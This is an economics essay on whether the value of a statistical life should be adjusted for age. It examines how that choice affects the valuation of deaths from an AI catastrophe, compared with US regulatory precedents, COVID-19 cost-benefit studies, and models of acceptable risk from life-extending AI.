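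The uniform VSL and the constant VSLY give nearly the same mean because of how analysts usually calculate a constant VSLY. *The value of life revisited* (Abelson, 2024) explains that they generally spread the VSL over about 40 years of remaining life. At a 3% discount rate, 40 years equal 23.1 discounted years, and $12 million divided by 23.1 is about $519,000. The five people in the example also have an average of 23.1 discounted years left, so valuing each of those years at $519,000 gives a mean of almost exactly $12 million per person. Kniesner and Viscusi's $516,000 is an average of values at different ages, so its closeness to $519,000 is partly luck. In a country with a much older population, the two methods would give different means.

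The wage curve gives a mean 20% lower, although it averages about $11.8 million over the ages it covers. The shortfall arises because the world has many children and young adults. The 5-year-old alone accounts for nearly half of it, and that is the person about whom the wage data contain no information at all. Other assumptions about the child change the mean as follows:

| Value of the 5-year-old's life | Mean for all five |
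|---|---|
| Near zero, if the curve keeps falling below 18 | $8.4 million |
| $6.1 million, the curve's value at 18 | $9.6 million |
| $12 million, the adult average | $10.8 million |
| $18 million, from parents' answers in the asthma survey | $12.0 million |

Using Ketcham and colleagues' figure of about $1 million for the 65-year-old, and the curve for everyone else, would lower the mean to $7.9 million. These changes are larger than those from the DALY age weights, but still small compared with the uncertainty about the size of the risk. Cutting Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion benefit by a fifth would leave a little over $500 billion, still more than their package costs.

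The wage curve also implies that delaying the catastrophe by ten years would raise the mean VSL of the five people by 11%, to $10.6 million, even though each would lose ten fewer years. The mean rises because the 20-year-old and the 30-year-old would have reached their best-paid years. Jones's representative American would be 50 instead of 40, but the curve gives a VSL of about $14 million at both ages, so it doesn't support Jones's cut from $10 million to $7.5 million. The curve may describe what people would pay at each age, but it is a poor measure of how much they lose by dying.

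Replacing the constant VSLY with the wage curve can also reverse comparisons with other programmes. Under the wage curve, a programme for 5-year-olds would have to prevent almost 8 deaths to match saving all five people, twice as many as under the constant VSLY. A programme for 65-year-olds would have to prevent only about 5. The wage curve therefore makes AI safety look better relative to childhood vaccines, whereas counting life-years made it look worse.

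Age can matter even with a uniform VSL if the benefit lasts. Hammitt points out that a cut in risk that continues year after year is worth less to older people, because they will probably live through fewer years of it. Suppose AI safety work lowered everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 in every future year. At $12 million per death prevented, that is worth $1,200 for each year a person is alive. Discounted at 3%, the total is about $35,000 for the 5-year-old and $16,000 for the 65-year-old, the same ratio as under the constant VSLY. Work that removed a danger confined to this year would be worth the same to both.

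### Young people in poor countries

The example so far has used an American VSL for everyone. People in poorer countries can afford to pay much less for safety, so their VSLs are lower. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reviewed 277 studies from 49 countries in *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*. The average VSL was about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in richer ones.

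For countries without good evidence of their own, the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, a chapter of that review, advises scaling the VSL in proportion to national income per head. The relationship may be steeper in poor countries. In another chapter, *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a 1% rise in income went with a 1.2% to 2.1% rise in the VSL in low- and middle-income countries. For the same rise in income, Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated a rise in the VSL of 0.5% to 0.7% within the United States and just over 1% elsewhere.

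Scaling VSL to income doesn't use age, but it gives less weight to the young because poor countries tend to have young populations. The median age is 18 in Nigeria and about 50 in Japan, which is far richer. An example with invented but fairly realistic numbers shows the effect. A world has fifty people, ten at each of the ages in the five-person example. Ten of the fifty live in a rich country with a VSL of $8 million, and the other forty live in a poor country with a VSL of $1 million.

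| Age | People in the rich country | People in the poor country | Share of people | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 20% | 14% |
| 20 | 2 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| 30 | 2 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| 45 | 2 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| 65 | 3 | 7 | 20% | 26% |

In this world the deaths of the 65-year-olds count for almost twice as much as those of the 5-year-olds, although neither country gives any weight to age. Pricing discounted life-years instead of deaths would raise the children's share to 19%, or to 25% if a year had the same price in both countries.

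Income also has a large effect on the total. At $12 million each, the lives of all 8.3 billion people would be worth about $100,000 trillion. At the OECD's population-weighted world average of $2.7 million, they would be worth about $22,000 trillion, less than a quarter as much. No age adjustment in the five-person example changes the total by nearly that proportion.

The usual reason for scaling to income is that a government shouldn't make poor people pay more for safety than they would choose to. That is a good reason for Nigeria not to copy American road-safety spending, but a weak reason to scale values for AI safety if rich countries pay for the work, because Nigerians would then get the protection for free. The OECD uses separate national values by default, but allows that a single value may suit policies that affect many countries, such as climate policies. With a single VSL, each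 of the five age groups would again account for 20% of the total.

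## Do regulators adjust the value of a life for age?

American regulators have twice valued lives differently by age and then stopped. The EPA dropped a lower value for older people in 2003, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) dropped a higher value for children in February 2026. Federal agencies now usually apply one VSL to everybody, but since January 2026 the EPA has put no money value on the deaths it prevents by cutting fine particles and ozone.

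### The senior discount

In 2002 President George W. Bush proposed the Clear Skies Act, which would have cut power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury by about 70%. EPA's *Technical Addendum* (2002) estimated the benefits in two ways. The Base Estimate valued preventing each death at about $6.1 million and put the benefits at $96 billion in 2020. The Alternative Estimate was $14.2 billion, partly because it used a lower VSL for older people. The proposal would have cost $6.5 billion, so its benefits exceeded its cost under both estimates.

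In the Alternative Estimate the VSL was $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for people over 70, or 37% less. The ratio came from British survey research published by Michael Jones-Lee in 1989, which implied that a 70-year-old would pay 63% as much as a 40-year-old for the same cut in risk. Later work by Jones-Lee and colleagues put the ratio at 92%. The EPA's analysts chose the lower figure to show the largest effect that age might have.

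Environmentalists called the lower value placed on older people's lives the "senior death discount". The EPA was then holding public meetings on how to better protect older people, and critics filled them. At one in Los Angeles, protesters wore stickers that read "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. The head of the EPA, Christine Todd Whitman, abandoned the method on 7 May 2003, according to a letter from Senator Joseph Lieberman in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*.

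The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agencies' rules, followed three weeks later, when its regulatory chief, John Graham, told the EPA and other agencies to stop using the discount. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003) quotes his memo. Graham had reportedly pressed for the discount earlier, but by then the evidence for it looked weaker. A study from the research institute Resources for the Future had found no meaningful variation with age in the United States, and Jones-Lee had told a newspaper, "I certainly wouldn't argue for my 1982 figure."

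The discount explained little of the gap between the two estimates. The Alternative Estimate also included only deaths from short-term exposure to pollution, which reduced the number prevented from 11,900 to 7,200. It based its VSL only on surveys, leaving out the higher figures from wage studies, and assumed that most victims would have lived only five more years. Together with the discount, these changes cut the value of the prevented deaths from $88.9 billion to $9.4 billion. Even if every victim had been old enough for the discount, removing it would have added only about $5.5 billion.

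The protesters also missed that, despite the "discount", the EPA's analysts valued an older person's death from pneumonia more highly than a younger person's. The analysts spread the $3.7 million over 35 remaining years and the $2.3 million over ten, which made a year worth $163,000 for a younger person and $258,000 for an older one. They then assumed that someone who died of pneumonia lost five years at any age, which put a 40-year-old's death at $0.79 million and a 70-year-old's at $1.25 million.

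Graham made a similar point in his defence, citing values from recent rules of $172,000 per year of life for younger people and $273,000 for older people. The argument depends on everyone losing the same few years, but an AI catastrophe would take all the years a person had left. With Graham's values and a 3% discount rate, preventing the deaths in the five-person example would be worth $5.0 million for the 5-year-old, $3.7 million for the 45-year-old and $3.6 million for the 65-year-old. The higher value for an older person's years brings the 65-year-old almost level with the 45-year-old and raises the total for all five people by about 7%.

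### What Circular A-4 says

In September 2003, OMB put much of Graham's advice into Circular A-4, the government's guide to regulatory analysis. Under the guide, agencies should not adjust the VSL for age. They may also present estimates based on life-years, but should then place a higher value on each year for older people. Graham had warned in his memo that a simple count of life-years could "underestimate benefits significantly" for rules that mainly help older people. The guide also says that children's lives should count for at least as much as adults' unless there is specific and compelling evidence otherwise.

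The Center for Effective Government objected that even with a higher price per year, older people's lives would still be valued less because they have fewer years left. The figures for the five people show that this is usually right when a death takes away someone's full life expectancy. But under the guide, life-year results appear alongside VSL results, which treat all ages alike.

The Biden administration replaced the guide in November 2023. The new version changed little on age. It still pointed agencies to both the VSL and life-years, and it kept the minimum for children. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that it applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but that OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text. Susan Dudley, a regulation scholar at George Washington University, gives the same dates. The 2003 version seems to be still in force in late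 2026.

For a catastrophe some years away, the change in discount rate matters more than either guide's advice on age. The 2023 guide used 2% a year, while the 2003 guide uses both 3% and 7%. Shulman and Thornley's package would prevent deaths valued at $1.27 trillion in ten years' time. The present value of that benefit is about $1.04 trillion at 2%, $945 billion at 3% and $646 billion at 7%.

Agencies are allowed to count life-years but rarely do. In 2024, the CPSC knew of no regulatory agency that used them in its main results. The Department of Health and Human Services used them only in sensitivity tests, which show how much a result changes when an analyst changes one assumption. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a reason for this caution. Some economists think life-years would be the better measure in theory, but researchers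 still have to work out how the value of an extra year differs between childhood and old age.

### Twice the value for a child

The CPSC approved its guidance by three votes to two in March 2024. The agency took its adult VSL of $13 million from the Department of Health and Human Services and doubled it to $26 million for anyone under 18 (Federal Register, 2024).

The doubling applied to the CPSC's main results. The 2024 guidance put the higher value in the "primary estimate of benefits", although the notice that later withdrew the guidance describes the value as one "for purposes of sensitivity analysis". The CPSC had already tried higher values for children in sensitivity tests, for its rules on window-blind cords and on furniture that can tip over, and it wrote the guidance partly to go beyond such tests.

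The CPSC based the higher value on surveys of what parents would pay to protect their children. Two reviews of that research identified five publications in which a child's VSL was 1.2 to 2.9 times an adult's, with a midpoint of about two. The CPSC also cited safety caps on medicines, the large market for baby-proofing products, and laws in which Congress told it to prioritize children. Commissioner Richard Trumka, in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value We Place on Saving Children's Lives*, called children "the most valuable asset to our future as a nation". If people value children's safety more than their own, a uniform VSL understates the value of rules that protect children.

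Eight people or groups commented on the draft. Five wanted a separate value for children, but only three of them endorsed doubling it. The opponents were the Toy Association and the economists Kniesner and Viscusi, who also made their case in an article for the Cato Institute. Kniesner and Viscusi used the window-blind rule as their example. Its benefits fell far short of its costs with an ordinary VSL. They still fell short when the CPSC doubled the VSL for children, but came close when it was tripled. Kniesner and Viscusi concluded that an agency free to pick the multiple could make a bad rule look worthwhile.

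The CPSC withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to a single VSL for all ages. In its announcement, the CPSC (2026) criticised the earlier policy for "double-counting the lives of children". The formal notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives more careful reasons, some better than others.

One objection to setting a child's value of a statistical life (VSL) at twice an adult's is that the evidence was too thin. There were few surveys, and they included parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida. They were about cancer, respiratory disease and food poisoning, not dangerous products, and some of the differences between children and adults were not statistically significant. These criticisms are fair, but they don't show that the two values are equal. Leaving out the French and Italian studies, as critics seemed to want, would have raised the midpoint ratio to 2.25, and the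 only survey that covered the whole United States found a ratio of exactly two.

The sudden drop at 18 is harder to defend. Under the guidance, a person's VSL fell by $13 million on their eighteenth birthday and then stayed the same until death. Lisa Robinson of Harvard, who had co-written the reviews behind the policy, called this unrealistic and suggested alternatives in which the value changes gradually, such as pricing life-years. The withdrawal notice also wrongly states that the guidance never defined a child; the 2024 text says "younger than 18".

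The CPSC had considered valuing life-years. At a discount rate of 2%, an infant has 39.7 discounted years left and an American adult of average age has 24.2, so the infant's death would count for 1.6 times as much. The ratio would be smaller for older children. The CPSC rejected this method partly because it assumes that a year is worth the same at every age. It also worried about having to forecast deaths at each year of childhood, sometimes from only a handful of past cases. This forecasting problem would not arise in valuing an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, because the victims' ages would be those of the whole population.

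The two remaining reasons are consistency across agencies and legal risk. Other agencies use one VSL, and if each chose its own value for children, nobody could compare their rules. In 2024 the CPSC claimed that, as an independent agency, it did not have to follow OMB's guidance, but it now accepts that a February 2025 executive order requires it to. The notice also warns that courts might strike down rules that rest on an unusual multiplier. In 2023 a federal appeals court threw out the CPSC's window-covering rule and criticised mistakes in its arithmetic.

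The doubling would not have affected some of the CPSC's most important work for children, because Congress lets the agency write rules for cots and other durable baby products without a full cost-benefit analysis.

### No price for cleaner air

While the CPSC was preparing to return to a single VSL, the EPA stopped giving any money value to the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. It made the change in a final rule, released on 12 January 2026, on emissions from combustion turbines, which generate electricity for power grids and data centres. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, called it a major break from precedent. The EPA said that earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision, though it would still estimate the emissions. According to an internal email cited in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop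 Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the same language will go into every proposal from the EPA's air office.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that outside scientists had repeatedly reviewed its methods. They also point out that costs are uncertain. The turbine analysis has six lines on that uncertainty but still reports the costs in dollars.

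An EPA spokeswoman answered critics by saying that the agency still considers the health effects and that "dollars and cents don't define" their worth. Caroline Cecot, a law professor writing in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*, is unconvinced, because deaths predictably get less weight when analysts put a dollar value on the costs but not on the deaths. Cecot seems right, since a benefit with no dollar figure is easy to treat as zero, and the EPA's recent VSL was $12 million.

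The new policy makes no distinction by age, but it mostly affects older people, because they are the main victims of air pollution. In the Clear Skies analysis, people aged 65 and over accounted for 79% of the prevented deaths from causes other than chronic lung disease. The 2003 discount would have cut the VSL for that age group by 37%.

### Life-years in Britain and the European Union

European officials have been more willing to put a monetary value on life-years, at least for air pollution. In Britain the method depends on the hazard. The Department for Transport values each prevented road death at roughly £2 million, whatever the victim's age. Analysts of air pollution count life-years instead, because dirty air often kills people who were already near death. The 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book, the British counterpart to Circular A-4, valued a year in full health at £70,000.

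The two British methods give similar answers for a catastrophe. At the Treasury's health discount rate of 1.5% a year, the five people in the example have an average of 31.3 discounted years of life left. If all those years are healthy, they are worth about £2.2 million per person.

When the European Commission's consultants assessed its clean-air strategy in 2005, they valued the benefits both per death and per life-year. One set of their values was €980,000 per death and €52,000 per life-year. Each person killed by fine particles lost about ten years of life, so counting life-years roughly halved the benefits. At the same values, counting life-years would raise the value of preventing an AI catastrophe. The five people would lose 44.8 years each on average, worth €2.3 million per person, which is more than twice the value per death.

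### What an official analysis of AI safety would look like

No US agency appears to have published a cost-benefit analysis of an AI safety measure that puts a value on deaths in a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley are outside researchers who imitated the government's method in their calculation. A presidential order requires agencies to analyse their own significant regulations, but it doesn't cover laws passed by Congress or promises made by AI companies.

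If an agency did write such an analysis under the 2003 guide, it would count every American death equally in its main result, as Shulman and Thornley do. It could add a second result based on life-years, with a higher dollar value per year for older people. The analysis would also focus on people in the United States, who are about 4% of the people an extinction would kill.

The table applies the two abandoned age rules to the five-person example and to Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion. The last column uses the ages of Americans, of whom about 22% are under 18 and 18% are 65 or over, and assumes the senior discount begins at 65.

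| Rule | Five deaths count as | Change | Benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package |
|---|---|---|---|
| One VSL for all ages (current guide) | 5.00 | – | $646 billion |
| 37% less for older people (2003) | 4.63 | −7% | about $600 billion |
| Double for under-18s (2024 to 2026) | 6.00 | +20% | about $790 billion |

All three benefits are well above the $400 billion cost. Doubling has the largest effect because it raises the VSL for children without lowering anyone else's, which increases the average. The effect would be larger for the world as a whole, where nearly three in ten people are under 18. Replacing Shulman and Thornley's $7 million VSL with the EPA's $12 million would raise the benefit to $1.1 trillion, a bigger change than either age rule makes.

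The EPA's new argument would be a more serious obstacle. The policy covers only its air office, so it would not bind an agency that dealt with AI. But researchers have spent hundreds of millions of dollars studying how fine particles affect health, whereas estimates of the risk from AI come largely from surveys and personal judgement. Officials who find the evidence on fine particles too uncertain to put a dollar value on would hardly accept the evidence on AI. They would then report what a safety rule costs AI companies but give no figure for its main benefit, so it would make no difference whether or how they adjusted the value of a life for age.

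When analysts cannot estimate a benefit well, the 2003 guide suggests that they instead work out how large it would have to be to justify the cost. With a VSL of $12 million and a discount rate of 7%, Shulman and Thornley's package would justify its cost if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 0.036 percentage points. The threshold would be 0.039 points with the senior discount and 0.030 points with the double value for children.

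## Why did age matter so much in valuing COVID-19 deaths?

In the spring of 2020, economists estimated how much it was worth paying to prevent deaths from COVID-19. Some valued every death prevented at about $10 million, whatever the person's age, while others adjusted for the years the person had left to live. Because most people who died of COVID-19 were old, this adjustment could cut the total by more than half. It hardly changes the total for an AI catastrophe that kills everyone.

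### Three rules for one set of deaths

Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2020), in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?*, began with the 88,243 COVID-19 deaths that US authorities counted between February and the end of May 2020. People aged 65 and over accounted for 80.7% of these deaths but only about 16% of the population. A third of the dead were 85 or older, and just 126 were under 25.

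They then valued the deaths in three ways, each starting from a VSL of $10.63 million for a 40-year-old. The first applied that value to everyone. The second used a constant VSLY of $455,484 per discounted year. The third varied the value with age, following Aldy and Viscusi's wage curve, and kept it flat below 18 and above 62.

| Age at death | Share of deaths | Uniform VSL | Constant VSLY | Wage curve |
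|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 0.1% | $10.63m | $12.64m to $13.88m | $5.38m |
| 25–34 | 0.7% | $10.63m | $11.76m | $8.50m |
| 35–44 | 1.7% | $10.63m | $10.63m | $10.63m |
| 45–54 | 4.8% | $10.63m | $9.19m | $10.72m |
| 55–64 | 12.0% | $10.63m | $7.54m | $8.15m |
| 65–74 | 20.8% | $10.63m | $5.68m | $8.15m |
| 75–84 | 26.8% | $10.63m | $3.72m | $8.15m |
| 85 and over | 33.1% | $10.63m | $2.03m | $8.15m |
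| **Average per death** | – | **$10.63m** | **$4.47m** | **$8.31m** |

Robinson's summary, *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), gives the last average as $8.5 million, but the deaths and values in the table produce $8.31 million.

Four in five victims were over 65, so that average depends mostly on the assumption that the curve stays flat at ages with no wage data. Aldy and Viscusi's other curve, which does not correct for when people were born, gives an average of only $4.18 million.

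### When the rules disagree

All three rules give the same answer for a 40-year-old because that is where Robinson and her co-authors fixed them. For any other group of victims, the gap between a uniform VSL and a constant VSLY depends on one ratio:

(value at a constant VSLY) / (value at a uniform VSL) = (victims' average discounted years left) / (discounted years left at 40).

A 40-year-old American has 23.3 discounted years of life left. The people who died of COVID-19 lost an average of 9.8, which is 0.42 times as many. If a disaster killed Americans of every age at the same rate, its victims would lose an average of about 22.0, or 0.94 times as many as the 40-year-old has left. The table below applies the values from Robinson's paper to three groups of victims.

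| Victims | Uniform VSL | Constant VSLY | Wage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who died of COVID-19 | $10.6m | $4.5m | $8.3m |
| Americans of all ages | $10.6m | $10.0m | $8.0m |
| Americans under 25 | $10.6m | $13.1m | $5.4m |

When the victims have the same age distribution as the population, the uniform VSL and the constant VSLY produce nearly the same total value. The total from the wage curve is still about a quarter lower than the one from the uniform VSL, because the curve assigns such low values to the lives of children and young adults.

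The uniform VSL and the constant VSLY also nearly agreed for the five-person example, at $12 million per death and $516,000 per discounted year. If the victims are instead five people aged 80, each with nine years left (7.8 after discounting), the uniform VSL still gives $60 million, but the constant VSLY gives $4.0 million each, or $20 million in all.

Using a constant VSLY can give a death a value far below the uniform VSL but never far above it, so the two methods differ more for old victims than for young ones. At a discount rate of 3%, a baby has only about 30% more discounted years left than a 40-year-old, while someone close to death has almost none.

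Many of the victims were also ill before they caught the virus. Robinson and her co-authors assumed that the victims would otherwise have lived as long as other people their age, though 93% of the death records listed more than one cause. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, cite a study of existing illnesses. Allowing for these lowers their estimate of the average victim's remaining life from 14.1 years to 13, so the victims' ages matter much more than their ill health.

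### What was social distancing worth?

The choice of rule could decide whether social distancing was worth its cost. *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve* (Thunström, Newbold and colleagues, 2020) estimated that it would save 1.24 million American lives and cost $7.2 trillion in lost output, for a net benefit of $5.2 trillion at $10 million per life. Robinson and colleagues reworked the estimate and found a net benefit of about $3.1 trillion using the wage curve, but a net loss of $1.7 trillion using the constant VSLY.

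Greenstone and Nigam (2020), in *Does Social Distancing Matter?*, let the value of a statistical life (VSL) vary with age. They estimate the benefit of social distancing at about $8 trillion, or $60,000 per American household, with roughly 90% going to people aged 50 or over. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, social distancing would save 1.7 million lives, 1.1 million through fewer infections and 600,000 by keeping intensive care units from being overwhelmed.

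The values came from an economic model of how consumption and health change over a lifetime. According to ProMarket, the value of a life peaked at $16.1 million around age 30 and fell to $3.7 million for people in their seventies and $1.5 million for those over 80. People over 70 accounted for two-thirds of the deaths prevented but less than 40% of the benefit.

The average is about $4.5 million per death prevented, almost the same as under Robinson's constant VSLY, even though Greenstone and Nigam's curve rises and then falls as the wage curve does. Their curve falls much further in old age than the wage curve. A uniform VSL would have raised their total to $18.7 trillion.

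Hall and his co-authors asked how much of one year's consumption Americans would give up to avoid the deaths altogether. (The Jones among them later used the pandemic as a benchmark for spending on AI safety.) Their first approximation is

share of a year's consumption = death rate × value of a year of life × average years lost.

"Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths" estimates how much of one year's consumption people would give up to avoid the pandemic's deaths. It uses a death rate of 0.81% from an early Imperial College London study, values a year of life at six times a person's annual consumption, and assumes that each victim would lose 14.5 years. Multiplying these numbers gives 70.5%. But a deep cut in consumption hurts more per dollar than a small one, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 41%. With a death rate of 0.44%, the corrected figure is 28%.

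This calculation counts life-years. Counting deaths instead would mean using a full VSL for every victim, which Hall's team note amounts to assuming that each had 40 years left. The table compares the two methods for COVID-19 and for a disease that kills as many people but across all age groups, with victims who had an average of 44.8 years left, as in the five-person example.

| Who dies | Counting life-years | Counting deaths |
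|---|---|---|
| COVID-19's victims, with 14.5 years left | 41% | 66% |
| People of all ages, with 44.8 years left | 69% | 66% |

The method changes the answer by 25 percentage points for COVID-19 but by three for the disease that strikes all ages equally.

The largest estimate Hall and his co-authors discuss is $65 trillion, by the economist Luigi Zingales. He assumed 7.2 million deaths, with 50 years of life lost for each. With 14.5 years lost per death, the same calculation would give about $19 trillion.

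### Was the VSL the right tool?

Matthew Adler, the Duke University law professor who led the fair-innings study discussed earlier, thinks economists should not have used the VSL for the pandemic at all. One of his reasons is the size of the risk. In The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking Benefit-Cost Analysis for COVID-19* (2020), he describes a 50-year-old who earns $60,000 a year and faces a 1% risk of dying from the virus. This person's VSL is $9 million, which implies that removing the risk is worth $90,000. In Adler's model, the person would pay only $47,000 to remove it.

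The usual defence of cost-benefit analysis is that if a policy passes, the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Adler simulated an American population in which the old faced the greatest danger and stricter lockdowns saved more lives but cost more income. Valuing the lives with a VSL made every lockdown look better than none, even one that cost 80% of GDP. But once the cost reached 37% of GDP, those who gained could no longer have compensated those who lost.

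Adler prefers to add up a policy's effects on people's well-being, with or without a prioritarian weighting. In the simulation, this approach favoured a much milder lockdown than the VSL did, partly because the VSL gives so much weight to the rich. Adler argues in the full paper, published in CEPR's *Covid Economics* (2020), that using a constant VSLY would not fix the problem.

In *How to Balance Lives and Livelihoods in a Pandemic*, Adler, Bradley and colleagues (2023) point out that a single VSL ignores the common belief that it is worse to die young, and that COVID-19 made this problem "especially pressing". Kniesner, a co-author of the work on VSL and age described earlier, disagrees in *What Are 750,000 Senior COVID Deaths Worth?*, arguing that what matters is how much people will pay to reduce the risk, not how many years they have left.

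Adler's point about large risks applies to an AI catastrophe whatever the victims' ages. Jones's rough figure of $100,000 for avoiding a 1% risk would fall by about half if people had to pay it from one year's income instead of over two decades.

Hammitt also doubts that people would pay as much for large reductions in risk as the standard model predicts. In that model, someone with $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million would pay $990 to cut this year's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and more than $48,000 to cut it by 1 in 100. Hammitt finds the second figure implausible because American households with about that much income already spend $54,000 a year on housing, food and everything else.

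A disease that mainly kills old people also increases the risk to each of them. The early projection of 2.2 million American deaths meant an average risk of about 7 in 1,000. Hammitt calculates that the risk would be 2 in 100 if all the victims were over 65, but he assumes there are 100 million Americans of that age. The census figures in Robinson's paper show 54 million, which makes the risk about 4 in 100. At that level, the VSL is a very poor guide to what people could pay. If a disaster killed as many people but struck all ages equally, everyone's risk would be about 7 in 1,000.

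Other features of the pandemic may have raised the value of preventing a death. People tend to pay more to avoid risks that they dread, do not understand or cannot control, and Robinson reports research suggesting that this could as much as double the VSL. Doubling the $4.5 million average under a constant VSLY would give about $9 million, offsetting most of the reduction for age. The evidence for such a large adjustment is limited, but the case for applying it to a threat from AI is probably at least as strong as for a virus.

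### AI disasters that would strike unevenly

The fewer people a disaster kills, the more their ages can differ from everyone else's. The next table shows the average value of a death in the five-person example if a disaster kills only the youngest or only the oldest, using a constant VSLY of $516,000. With a uniform VSL, the average is always $12 million.

| Number killed out of five | If the youngest die | If the oldest die |
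|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15.0m | $6.8m |
| 2 | $14.5m | $8.8m |
| 3 | $14.0m | $10.2m |
| 4 | $13.2m | $11.1m |
| 5 | $11.9m | $11.9m |

Shulman and Thornley's threshold for a global catastrophe is 5 billion deaths, about 60% of people. Even if only the oldest 60% died, the values given by a constant VSLY and a uniform VSL would differ by just 15%. The gap could be wider in the United States, where people are older. If the oldest 60% of Americans died, a constant VSLY would value their deaths about 24% lower than a uniform VSL would. That would reduce the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package from $646 billion to about $490 billion, which is still more than its cost.

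Valuations can differ much more for smaller disasters. For instance, someone might use AI to design a virus, and it would be hard to predict its victims' ages from past pandemics. Kniesner reports that older people accounted for about 750,000 of the first million American deaths from COVID-19, but only 1% of deaths in the 1918 flu pandemic. If an engineered virus killed a million Americans with the same ages as COVID-19's victims, preventing those deaths would be worth $10.6 trillion at Robinson's uniform VSL and $4.5 trillion at her constant VSLY. If it killed a million people under 25, the constant VSLY would give the higher figure, $13.1 trillion.

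An AI system, or someone using one, might disrupt trade or farming badly enough to cause a famine, which tends to kill small children and old people first. If half the victims were 5 and half were 80, the average value per death under a constant VSLY would be $9.5 million. This is not very far below the uniform $12 million, because the children's many remaining years partly make up for the old people's few. Under the wage curve, both groups have below-average values, so the average would be only about $7.8 million.

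The first people to die from an attack on power grids or other infrastructure would probably be those who depend on hospitals, medical equipment or heating, many of them old and some already close to death. At that stage, counting life-years would give a much lower loss than counting deaths. If the failure lasted long enough to cut off food and clean water, it would also kill healthy people of all ages, and the two methods would give closer results.

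These differences could affect how a funder divides money among AI risks. Under a uniform VSL, preventing one expected American death is worth the same whether the danger is extinction or a virus that mainly kills old people. Under Robinson's constant VSLY, preventing a death from extinction is worth 2.2 times as much as preventing one from a virus with COVID-19's age pattern. A funder who counts life-years would therefore spend more of the budget on preventing extinction, unless work on the virus could save more than twice as many lives for the same money.

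## What if advanced AI would also lengthen lives?

The calculations so far have assumed that people who escape an AI catastrophe live a normal lifespan, but some people expect much longer lives. If AI systems could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, then delaying those systems would also mean that some people die who could have been saved, and a person might reasonably accept some risk of catastrophe for a chance to live for centuries. Age conventions matter far more in that choice than in valuing prevention alone.

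In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to be launched. He takes a person-affecting view and sets aside future generations. Because about 170,000 people already die every day, he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

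### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would still die, but on average only after another 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

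(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This is the break-even risk, the chance of universal death at which launching leaves the expected value of existing people's lives unchanged.

The 97% break-even risk depends on AI adding centuries to people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life after AI were also twice as good. But the break-even risk stays high if AI adds centuries and each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. Bostrom also considers a curve of this kind, with a steepness taken from surveys about length of life. Applied to 40 and 1,400 years, it lowers the break-even risk only to 93%. The √T curve from the fair-innings section, applied to the whole lifetimes of the five people in the example, gives about 89% if AI adds exactly 1,400 years to each.

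### Jones on growth and mortality

Jones had found earlier that longer lives could justify taking large risks. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones considers an AI that would greatly speed up economic growth but might kill everyone. The figures below come from the 2023 working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma*.

In the version of the model that allows for longer lives, AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year. It may also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The largest acceptable risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

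| γ | Largest acceptable risk if AI brings only growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, people who are already well off gain little from more consumption, so they would accept little risk of death to get it. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1% risk. Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way because mortality reductions and existential risk are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units".

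A simple calculation explains most of the increase. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and people also die at 1% a year, so future well-being loses 2% of its weight each year. A constant stream of well-being is then worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of well-being today. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or 66.7 years. Someone with 50 years' worth could accept a 25% chance of losing everything to get 66.7.

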